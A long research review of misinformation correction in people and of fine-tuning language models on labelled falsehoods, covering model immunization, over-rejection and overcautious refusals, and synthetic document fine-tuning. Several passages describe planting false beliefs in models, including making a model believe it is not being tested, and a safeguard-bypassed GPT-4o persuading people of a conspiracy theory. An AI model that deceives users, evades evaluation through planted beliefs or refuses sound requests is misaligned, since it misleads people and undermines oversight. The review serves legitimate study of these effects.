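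The gap and integration explanations overlap, since people may keep the false claim because they have nothing to replace it with. Another explanation is that some readers don't believe the correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists people's willingness to accept a retraction among the things that change the size of the effect. Doubt would be fairly reasonable in the warehouse story, because the oily smoke and explosions are still part of the story after the investigator withdraws the only thing that explained them.

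### How large the effect is

Across many studies, the average effect is much smaller than in the original experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a barely significant correlation of –0.05, which corresponds to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times before it was corrected, or when the correction came late. Walter and Tukachinsky interpreted this pattern as support for theories in which people build mental models of events.

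A newer meta-analysis gives a larger figure, after a dispute about what it had measured. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of science misinformation and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful (0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure averaged two different measures. The first is how far belief falls after a correction. The second, which the meta-analysis counted as negative, is how far belief stays above the level of people who never met the claim.

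Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the procedure to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more they wanted to lose but didn't. The average is zero, even though the diet had an effect. When Simmons separated the two effects in the same data, corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations but left it 0.39 standard deviations above the level without exposure.

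In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) use a different statistical model and estimate the benefit of corrections at 0.39. They defend the pooling partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish experiments in which corrections failed or false beliefs barely persisted. If so, both of the separate averages are probably too high. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much, and the fourfold gap between the two meta-analyses supports this advice. Both meta-analyses still find that corrections help and that false claims keep some influence afterwards.

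Even that has exceptions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second copy rebutted each of its false claims. Afterwards, people believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation. But the rebuttal was unusually thorough, and the researchers asked about belief directly and immediately, so any continued influence was unlikely to show up.

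### What a fine-tuned model should do

If people keep using a corrected claim because rejecting it leaves a gap in their account of events, training a model on a correction that fills the gap should work better than training it on a bare "false". This might hold because a model asked when the Ansel Bridge opened has to produce some year. If the training text only labels 1931 as false, 1931 is still the only year it links to the bridge. Adding "it opened in 1954" gives the model another year to produce. A positive result would be useful to developers, but it would be weak evidence that models and people share a mechanism, because a model could behave this way without anything like a reader's account of events.

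The same prediction has more demanding versions. Suppose the false text says that the bridge opened in 1931 to serve a new steelworks. If a correction gives only the right year, the prediction is that the model will keep saying the bridge was built to serve the steelworks, which is also false. If models resemble Connor Desai and Reimers' participants, explaining that the wrong date began as a misprint in a guidebook should add little.

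A failure of retrieval would produce the possible pattern described in the previous section, where the model rejects the 1931 date when a question quotes it but uses it when asked about the centenary. If that is the cause, a reminder in the prompt that some published dates for the bridge are wrong should restore the right answer. The reminder might simply make any model more cautious about dates, so to be sure that it recovers something the model learned, an experimenter would also have to give it to a second model that never trained on the correction.

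If integration is the problem, the same correction should work better next to the claim in one training example than in a separate document. Hey and colleagues' result also suggests putting the label before the claim. A separate reason to try this with a language model is that a label placed after the claim can't affect how the model predicts the claim itself.

Whichever explanation is right, direct questions will probably miss part of the effect. In the shop experiment, only 13% of readers across all three groups named paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, but about 65% referred to them somewhere in their answers as though they had been involved. A developer who asks a model only whether the myth is true could likewise miss its influence on the model's other answers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which follows misinformation from factual answers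 to downstream decisions, cites Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article.

### Where the comparison is weak

People who read the warehouse story read the claim and the correction within a few minutes, as parts of one episode, and know that the same investigator sent both. They can forget this later, but they at least start with a memory of the episode.

Fine-tuning changes a model through many small updates to its weights, usually from examples in shuffled order. If a claim and its correction are in separate examples, the correction may come first, or hours of other training may fall between them. The model keeps no separate record of either one. It can learn that a particular source is unreliable only if the text names the source and training on that text changes the weights accordingly. A model may therefore have no equivalent of "retrieving the correction", even if it shows the predicted behaviour.

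Another difference is that participants have no opinion about the closet before they open the booklet, whereas a model may already know a popular myth well before fine-tuning.

A model that reads a false statement in its prompt is a closer parallel to the warehouse task. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added misinformation to questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. The models followed the misinformation 31% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to correct it. They had the false statement in their prompt when they answered, much as people in the warehouse task have just read the booklet, whereas a fine-tuned model would answer without the statement in its prompt.

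## Fine-tuning on false claims paired with corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct proposal for training on labelled falsehoods in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They suggest training a language model on a small number of known falsehoods, each marked as false, much as a vaccine gives the body a weakened germ. They call this *model immunization* and predict that a model trained this way will be less likely to produce such claims than one that has never seen them, which is close to predicting a negative exposure effect. In their experiments, the trained models rejected many more false claims, but the results can't show whether the false claims caused the improvement or whether the models still accept true ones.

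### What goes into the dose

Vaccine manufacturers weaken a germ before putting it in a vaccine, while model immunization relies on the label to make a false claim harmless. The vaccine analogy doesn't settle whether a label can do that, which is the point in dispute. Raza and colleagues answer the objection that this training would poison the model by saying that labels and corrections keep it from learning the claims as facts. The evidence they cited for this in 2025 was a computer-vision study about fine-tuning on masked images.

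The proposal has four design features. The *dose* is small, with false claims making up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. The *labelling* is explicit, with a correction or an explanation for every false claim. *Quarantine* means the developer stores the false claims apart from other training data, confirms that fact-checkers have judged them false, and logs their use. *Diversity* means covering many kinds of falsehood, partly by adding machine-written examples to real ones. Quarantine can stop an unlabelled copy from getting into the ordinary data, but it can't change what the model learns from a claim once the claim is in the training text, so any protection at that stage has to come from the other three features.

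A revised version of the paper from 2026 gives the full training recipe. The data combines 1,611 false claims and their corrections with 30,609 question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia passages, so the false claims are exactly 5% of the examples. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of claims as 1,847, which would be 5.7%, so 1,611 is probably the number used. Training makes three passes through the data and uses QLoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them, here only in the attention layers.

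In a 2025 pilot experiment by Raza and colleagues, a model was given false claims as input and trained to produce refutations. This layout can keep a claim out of the training targets unless the refutation restates it (see the first section). One of the trained model's sample answers mentions the "hollow-Earth idea" before calling it a disproven myth. Raza and colleagues write that the loss penalises the model for reproducing a false claim, but training a model to produce refutations includes no such penalty.

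### What the experiments found

The pilot fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 500 false statements labelled as false. On 100 questions designed to draw out misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 60% to 78%. On 100 ordinary trivia questions, accuracy went from 85% to 84%. The model also trained on a small set of truthful answers, for which the paper cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Some of the gain may have come from those answers rather than the labelled falsehoods.

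The 2026 revision reports three larger experiments. In the first, four models were trained with a 5% dose. Their average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1 to 52.5, and they rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that weren't in the training data, up from 45.8%. In the second, which used only false claims about health for training, the rejection rate for new false claims was 84.2% for health, 68.5% for science and 61.8% for politics.

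The third experiment varied the dose from 0% to 20%, and the model lost some general knowledge at larger doses. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was 58.4 at 0%, 57.1 at 10% and 55.2 at 20%. The paper's text reports a loss of 1.9 points at the highest dose, but that is the drop from 10% to 20%. The drop from 0% to 20% is 3.2 points.

A bigger problem with the 0% row is that its scores are the same as the untrained model's, when a 0% dose should mean a model trained on the SQuAD pairs without any false claims. The experiment therefore has no arm that trained on true text alone. Reading-comprehension exercises seem unlikely to have taught the models to reject myths, so they probably learned this mostly from the 1,611 examples. But each example contains both a myth and its correction, and no comparison separates their effects. The corrections might have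 worked as well or better without the myths.

The test also uses claims that the models never trained on. That is the right way to find out whether immunity spreads to new myths, but the original worry was that models would repeat the myths they did train on. The results don't report how often the models assert those 1,611 myths when someone rewords the question. A model could reject three-quarters of all new myths and still have become more likely to answer "1931" when asked about the Ansel Bridge.

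### A model that rejects everything

A test must include true claims to detect *over-rejection*, which is when a model rejects true claims as well as false ones. A model that replies "That is false" to every statement would score 100% on the 200 held-out false claims, well above the 76.0% that immunization achieved. It would also deny that water boils and that Paris is in France.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing half of the test matters. Suppose the untrained model wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and a test contains equal numbers of true and false claims.

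| Model | Rejects false claims | Rejects true claims | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 10% | 67.9% |
| Better at telling them apart | 76.0% | 10% | 83.0% |
| Only more suspicious | 76.0% | 32% | 72.0% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

The 32% comes from a standard model of true-or-false judgements. It assumes that the language model gives each claim a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold, and that the scores of true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If training only lowers the threshold, and this raises the rejection rate for false claims from 45.8% to 76.0%, the rate for true claims must rise from 10% to 32%. The second and third rows look identical in a test with no true claims.

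The results from health-only training fit either row. Corrections about health can't teach a model facts about politics, so whatever carried over was more general. The models might have learned how misinformation tends to sound, or just become more likely to reject any claim. The higher score on health suggests that they also learned something specific to that subject, unless false health claims were easier to spot in the first place. The gain on TruthfulQA is ambiguous in the same way, because the right answer there is often to deny a popular belief.

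Raza and colleagues name excessive scepticism as a risk and say that the small dose guards against it, but they don't measure such scepticism. In the pilot, many of the trained model's remaining wrong answers were overcautious refusals, which is a small warning sign.

In a related experiment, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Belief*) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. The notices asked for things like payments, passwords or schedule changes. A control version of each model had the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The researchers then tested all the models on 204 real scams and false claims and on 203 genuine requests. The models first rated how credible a message was, and then the user asked them to act on it with simulated tools.

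| | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on genuine and false notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama acted on false messages | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama acted correctly on genuine ones | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma acted on false messages | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma acted correctly on genuine ones | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |

Llama became much better at telling false messages from genuine ones. Gemma acted on fewer scams than Llama, so it would have ranked first in a test with only false messages, but it also failed to act on about one in six genuine requests.

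The control models took more harmful actions than the untrained ones, presumably because training only on genuine notices had taught them to comply. Training on false notices appears to cut harmful actions by 50 percentage points compared with the untrained Llama, but by 70 compared with the control. Leaving out the control can therefore hide a benefit as well as a harm. If training on SQuAD made Raza and colleagues' models more likely to accept false claims, then training on false claims and corrections helped more than the published comparison suggests.

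Much of the protection depended on asking the models to rate a message's credibility first. Without that question, Llama acted on 70.9% of false messages and Gemma on 43.8%, while both handled about 99% of genuine requests correctly. Llama's result also varied so much between three training runs that its true improvement over the control could be zero. The question seems to make the models more cautious, which helps with scams but, at least in Gemma, also interferes with genuine requests.

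Kanaan and colleagues also found that a model can become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. When they put machine-written examples in the prompt of Gemma-2-27B, a larger model, it gave lower credibility ratings both to other machine-written items and to official information, and it became worse at telling the two apart. Even an unrelated message in the prompt lowered both ratings. (Most of the machine-written items they checked were in fact true, so this part of the study measures distrust of a kind of text and not the detection of falsehoods.)

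This fine-tuning experiment shows what a fair test of immunization would need to include, but it doesn't measure the exposure effect, because the false message was in the prompt when the model acted and the attacks were new to it.

### When the corrections teach new facts

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's answers on subjects that the training text never mentions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers from the model to each of many trivia questions and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with their correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

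The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Stopping after five to ten passes through the data avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on questions outside the training set. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

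K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula gives 44.2% for a model that has fully learned a set of known facts and 28.6% for one that has fully learned a set of unknown facts. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning.

Three explanations seemed possible for why fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Training on unknown facts might teach it to guess, the new facts might use up limited storage, or they might interfere with similar facts already stored. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for interference. They first reproduced this loss of accuracy in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model.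 Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from 93% to 78% as it learned new ones, but there was no such fall when it trained only on facts it already knew.

They then taught the model invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. A million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes cut it by about 4. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names. If guessing or storage were the cause, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

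Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject is a direction in the network's internal space and learning a fact adds to a shared store. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by roughly

learning rate × (how far the step favours that answer) × (overlap between the new subject and the old one)

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. It represents a random code very differently from Milan, so training on a code does little harm.

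They also found two ways to limit the loss of known facts. In *self-distillation*, the training penalises the model for moving its predictions away from those of an earlier, frozen copy of itself. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The second method, training only the attention layers, kept known facts largely intact in the small model because it learned just 1% of the new ones. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers didn't restrict learning enough, and they had to train just one part of those layers to get the same protection.

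This matters for immunization, which also trains only attention layers and makes only three passes over the data. If that prevents models from learning new facts, as it did in the small model, the immunized models may have learned how to reply to dubious claims more than they learned the 1,611 corrections. That would explain why rejection spread so easily from health to politics, and would make over-rejection a more serious concern. In larger models, the training may well teach the corrections and also cause the damage.

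Other remedies reduce errors partly by making the model answer fewer questions. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the set, the model answered only 55.6% of the questions but got 61.8% of those right, compared with 38.8% when it had trained on the real answers and answered everything. It therefore answered about 34% of all questions correctly, fewer than when it had trained on the real answers.

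Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, instead edited the training responses to remove any claim the model couldn't reliably recall beforehand. They tested the result by asking for biographies of 500 people and scored each refusal as fully accurate, so a model that always refused would get 100. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method raised Qwen 3 4B's score from 34.1 to 76.4, but it also raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252 and halved the number of accurate claims. Part of the improvement was real, since most of those refusals were for people the ordinary model had made things up about, and 56.2% of the claims in the remaining biographies were accurate, up from 36.0%.

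Becker and colleagues also tested the same model on an equal mix of false-premise questions and sound ones. It refused 64% of the false-premise questions, up from 57% after ordinary fine-tuning. The reported precision implies that it also refused about 23% of the sound questions, up from about 12%, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. A test with only false-premise questions would have shown an improvement and missed this over-rejection.

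None of these studies of new facts trained models on labelled falsehoods, so how far their results apply depends on whether the myths were already in the model's training data. The flat-Earth claim and its refutation probably appeared there many times, so one more refutation changes the model little. A hoax about a recent event and its correction may both be new to the model. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with a million places, the damage depended on the names of the places and hardly at all on the kind of answer attached to them. A true correction about an unfamiliar subject might therefore do as much damage to other facts as the myth does. For example, training on "The Ansel Bridge opened in 1954" could make a model less reliable about real bridges with similar names. The exposure effect counts only assertions of the myth itself, so to detect this damage a developer would have to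 test the model on facts it answered correctly before the training.

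## Training on documents that say they are false

Raza and colleagues put a refutation beside every myth. A harder test of a label is to leave out the refutation and let the false text run on for a page, with only a warning at the top. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran this test to find out whether a model would resist training text that carries a clear sign of being false. For the most part it did not. The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, but it took up plausible ones about as readily as it did without a warning. The exception was a set of chats that instructed the model to pretend. ("Belief" here means only that a model answers and acts as if a claim were true.)

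### How to plant a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give the example of convincing a model that it is not being tested, to see how it behaves. The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on many machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true.

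Slocum and colleagues started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model generated ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as news reports and academic papers, then wrote and revised them. The researchers made 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every false claim, or about 20 million tokens per claim. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the mixture. Every false document began with a short fixed tag, which they masked.

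They did this for 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example | What stood against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |
| Subtly false | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four | Specialist knowledge |
| False event before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
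| False event after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |

The main test was a set of open questions about each fact. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false account or the true one. A second test used multiple-choice questions. In a third, harder test, the model was given both accounts in full and had to choose the more likely one.

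When the documents carried no warning that they were false, training firmly planted most of the plausible claims and planted the blatantly false ones less reliably. Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the trained model gave the result as 52% to 48% in favour. The models also used planted claims when answering questions about other things. One model, trained on an invented finding that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios, cited it when a user asked which courses a finance degree should require. Training on paraphrases of a single account, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but led to much less of this indirect use.

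### Warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues then put warnings at the top of every document. The shortest was one sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both weakened belief in the blatant facts but had little or no effect on the other grades.

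A model might overlook one bland sentence, so the researchers also varied how conspicuous the warning was. One version just called the document false, another called it a fake from "Makebelievistan", and a third spent several sentences explaining what was wrong with it. Again, the warnings reduced the model's belief only in the blatantly false claims.

The document format might also have been the problem, since a model tuned for conversation may be more critical in a conversation. The researchers turned the material into chats in which the assistant asserts the false fact, and trained on both sides of each chat. They put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but it had no effect on the plausible facts in either place.

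All of these warnings came before the false claims, where a label should work best. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily picked out the disclaimer and called the documents false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. After training, a model rated documents on the subject it was trained on as more realistic than before, and for the most plausible planted facts it rated them as more realistic than genuine web text.

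Training models on an explanation of the technique beforehand gave no protection either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before training them on the false facts. These models treated the false facts as true as often as the others did.

### Why the warnings did so little

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model may not use its ability to judge a document while training on it, or that it may register that the document is false and absorb the content anyway. Their experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

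The training loss gives some reason to expect the result in either case. One of the blatantly false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model has to learn the number to predict "450" in a document, because the generic warning doesn't contain it. As with the Ansel Bridge's date, the number can then also become more likely after a user's question, unless the model ties it to the warning. Apart from a stray recipe among the web texts, no training text without the warning gave 350°F, so training did little to tie 450°F to the warning.

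Other results fit this explanation. When the researchers revised a set of poor documents, belief in the claim rose substantially if the new versions stated it more directly and contradicted the false account less often. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions they cited mattered much less.

The plausibility of a fact mattered far more. The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question before fine-tuning. It accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

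Plausibility may also explain why the warnings seemed to have no effect except on the blatant facts. Belief in a planted fact typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the plausible facts was already high at 10,000. If a warning halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the same effect as 20,000 without them, which is still more than enough for a plausible fact. Belief in the blatant facts was still rising with extra documents, so the same warning would make a visible difference there. A run with warnings on 2,000 documents would test this explanation, and would be closer to the amount of text a developer might devote to one myth.

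A model's existing knowledge makes a false fact harder to plant but does not rule it out. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a blog post, used smaller Llama models and three blatantly false facts. It measured belief with a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Among statements related to the planted facts, those with very low starting probabilities rose more than those in the middle, but they also had more room to rise. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the least plausible planted claim, a piece of false baking advice, still ended lowest, rising from 0.09 to 0.47. The claim that arithmetic varies from place to place rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and the claim of a new dwarf planet rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

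The same post found damage beyond the planted facts. Before training, the probe's average gap between simple truths and simple falsehoods was 0.88. Training on false facts reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on two sets of ordinary dialogue did not change it. Training on mathematics also reduced it, to 0.75, so part of the loss may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

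### The exception: telling the model to pretend

In one set of chats, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) gave the false account, labelled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. The assistant then asserted the false facts, as in the other chats. After training, the researchers removed the prompt and asked their usual questions. Unlike after training on the other chats, the model showed no belief in any grade of fact.

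The same instruction at the top of documents was only partly successful:

| What accompanied the false text | Belief in blatant facts | Belief in plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long warning on documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| More conspicuous warnings on documents | Weaker | No reduction |
| Warning in chats | Weaker | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, on documents | None | Weaker on the hardest test |
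| Instruction to pretend, in chats | None | None |

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction caused training to change the part of the model that handles role-play and not the part it uses to answer truthfully. They call this likely, but they infer it from the pattern in the table. They did not use probes on the models trained on pretence, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

A simpler explanation may be that the replies in the pretence chats were already easy to predict, so training had little to change. In a separate experiment, a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned gave the false answers to open and multiple-choice questions when told to pretend that a false account was true. By contrast, a model can predict the claims in documents under a generic warning only by storing those claims in its weights.

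Sutradhar and Roger found some support for this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on false documents about roughly a thousand facts. Before each document came a masked block that stated the fact, with no mention of pretending. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the lowest rate, the model believed a fact when the block contained it, but without the block it believed the fact no more than it had before training. At two and four times that rate, the belief also appeared in answers without the block. Stating a false fact in the prompt can therefore confine the belief to that prompt without any mention of pretending, at least at a low learning rate. However, they used only about 500 documents per fact, which may be too few to instil a firm belief in any case.

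The simpler explanation does not easily account for the results with the longer warning, which also summarised the false account but did not stop the model from believing the plausible facts. It would help to repeat the training on the same chats with a system prompt that presents the false account as true. If the model again showed no belief once the prompt was removed, the instruction to pretend would not be what made the difference.

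The other models may also have been role-playing rather than believing their planted facts. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish belief from role-play, and suggests testing with harmful beliefs, which a model may refuse to act out. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test, using scenarios in which a false answer would do real harm. A model that was only told to pretend followed the false account much less often than the fine-tuned models did, both for subtle falsehoods and for false events set before the model's knowledge cutoff. This is evidence against role-play for those facts. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that planted beliefs may be role-play or may change with context.

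Planted beliefs may also fail to guide a model's behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used nearly the same method to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to keep the model from becoming worse in other ways when it learned to reward hack, but it did not. That belief was about what is acceptable, though, and a wrong date or temperature is simpler to learn. Someone who asks the model for a fact gets the same false answer whether or not the model believes it.

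### Bringing the subject up

Training on false documents also raises salience, meaning how readily a model brings up the documents' subject. After training on a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval, one model mentioned the drug in its advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Slocum and colleagues counted any such mention, whether or not the model's claim about the drug was true. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone brought up their planted subject much more often than the original model did, even in answer to distantly related questions.

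The researchers also told models that their recent training had included some false information, and asked them to identify it. In another version, they said the information was true. The models named the planted subject at similar rates in both cases. If their answers had depended on whether they treated the claims as true or false, the rates should have differed. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models named the subject because it was salient. A model that can list the myths from its training may therefore be listing salient subjects without treating them as false.

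This is probably because all the fine-tuning text concerns one subject, so a bias towards that subject lowers the loss on almost all of it. The bias also appears in the models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared this activity before and after fine-tuning, using the first few words of unrelated web text, and found that the differences indicated the subject of the training. An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

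Mixing in unrelated text removed most of these traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, adding the web texts reduced mentions, and the masked tag reduced them further. With the tag, the model can learn to raise the subject after the tag and leave it alone elsewhere. The final models still mentioned their subjects somewhat more than the original did, but far less than without these measures, and they believed the false facts about as strongly as before. So a developer can fix much of the salience and leave the false belief in place. (Salience was probably a smaller problem for Raza and colleagues, whose small dose of false claims covered many subjects.)

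Masking the user's side of a chat, as is usual in instruction tuning, weakened belief in the false facts. When Slocum and colleagues trained on both sides instead, chats planted false facts as well as documents did. The assistant's replies asserted the false facts in both versions, so the result doesn't show that masking a false claim stops a model from learning it. In their sample chat, the user asks about baking temperatures without giving one, and the assistant supplies the false figure of 450°F. Training on the user's messages may have strengthened belief because they added more text on the subject or because some of them assumed the false fact, but the comparison doesn't show which. It gives developers a modest reason to mask the user's side, but no reason to expect that this will protect a model when the replies repeat the myth.

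### How far this is from a labelled falsehood

The warnings were tiny compared with the text beneath them. The generic one comes to about 18 tokens, on top of a document of about 500:

18 / (18 + 500) ≈ 3.5%

The other 96.5% argues for the false claim or assumes it is true. Across 40,000 documents, that makes about 0.7 million tokens of warnings, compared with 20 million tokens that support the claim. In a short labelled falsehood such as "The claim that the Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 is false. It opened in 1954," the false claim takes up 6 of the 15 words, and the label and correction take up the other 9. A warning would need about 750 tokens to take up the same share of a training document as the label and correction do here.

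The share of each document taken up by the warning may not be decisive, since the longer warnings did no better on plausible facts. A 150-token warning, for example, would make up 23% of the text. But even the longer warnings came only at the top, and they identified what was false without putting the right answer next to each false claim. As in the warehouse experiments, a correction that supplies a replacement might work where a warning did not, but none of these runs tested that.

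The study also had no group of models trained only on true documents, so its results can't isolate an exposure effect. But after training on documents that carried a warning, the models believed both subtle falsehoods and invented past events more than the untrained model did, so the developer would have done better not to train on those subjects at all.

The main measure could have missed a smaller benefit from the warnings. The judge classed each answer as fitting the false account, fitting the true one or ambiguous, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous answers. If a model trained without warnings gave 80 false answers, 10 true and 10 ambiguous, and one trained with warnings gave 56, 7 and 37, both would score 89%, even though the share of all answers that were false had fallen from 80% to 56%. If the warnings mainly taught the models to hedge, neither this measure nor the multiple-choice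 test, which forces a choice, would have detected it.

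## Training on false posts and on corrected versions of them

Slocum and colleagues had no models trained only on true documents. *Misinformation Without Triggers*, by Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, compares models trained on real Facebook posts that spread a false claim with models trained on corrected versions of those posts. The models trained on corrected posts made far fewer false assertions. In a second set of experiments, though, models that had learned a falsehood and then its correction could state the fact correctly but fail at a task that depended on it.

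### The arson claim

During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, posts on Facebook falsely claimed that police had arrested 183 people for arson. According to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), police in New South Wales had announced legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences. That total included cautions, as well as 53 people accused of ignoring a fire ban and 47 who had dropped a lit cigarette or match. Police had charged only 24 people over deliberately lit bushfires. A later state inquiry, cited in *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022), found that people had lit just 11 of 11,744 fires in order to cause a bushfire.

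Tian and Rizoiu fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on three sets of text, training three models on each set with different random seeds. The first set contained 100 passages from posts that endorsed the claim, the second contained corrected versions of those passages, and the third had neutral text in their place. Each run used 256,000 tokens, and the false passages made up 4,500 of those in the first set (1.76%). The background text, the positions of the passages and the training schedule were the same for all three sets. All nine models were also trained on true passages about other kinds of police action, including the real total of 183, so a model could learn that number without the false posts.

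Each model then answered 12 questions, none of which contained the false claim. One asked for a short news brief about the police update. To calculate an assertion rate, two annotators who didn't know which model had written which answer counted the answers that said people had been arrested for arson, excluding those that only mentioned the claim or denied it.

| Training text | Asserted arson arrests | Gave a wrong number of people charged over deliberate fires | Wrong threshold decisions |
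|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

(The last column comes from a separate set of questions, discussed below.)

The false posts clearly had an effect. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur about twice in a thousand tries. That figure overstates the certainty because it wrongly treats each model's 12 answers as independent. But all three models trained on the false posts made the claim, in 2 to 8 of their 12 answers, while the three trained on corrected posts made it only 3 times in total. A much smaller amount of false text may be enough, since a single run with just 25 false passages produced the claim in 6 of 12 answers.

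The difference between the corrected posts and the neutral text could easily be chance. If four assertions fell at random among the 72 answers, they would split between the two groups at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 about 61% of the time. But the samples are too small to show that the corrected posts were harmless. A 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points fewer assertions to 19 more, and it would be wider if it accounted for the answers coming from only three models per group.

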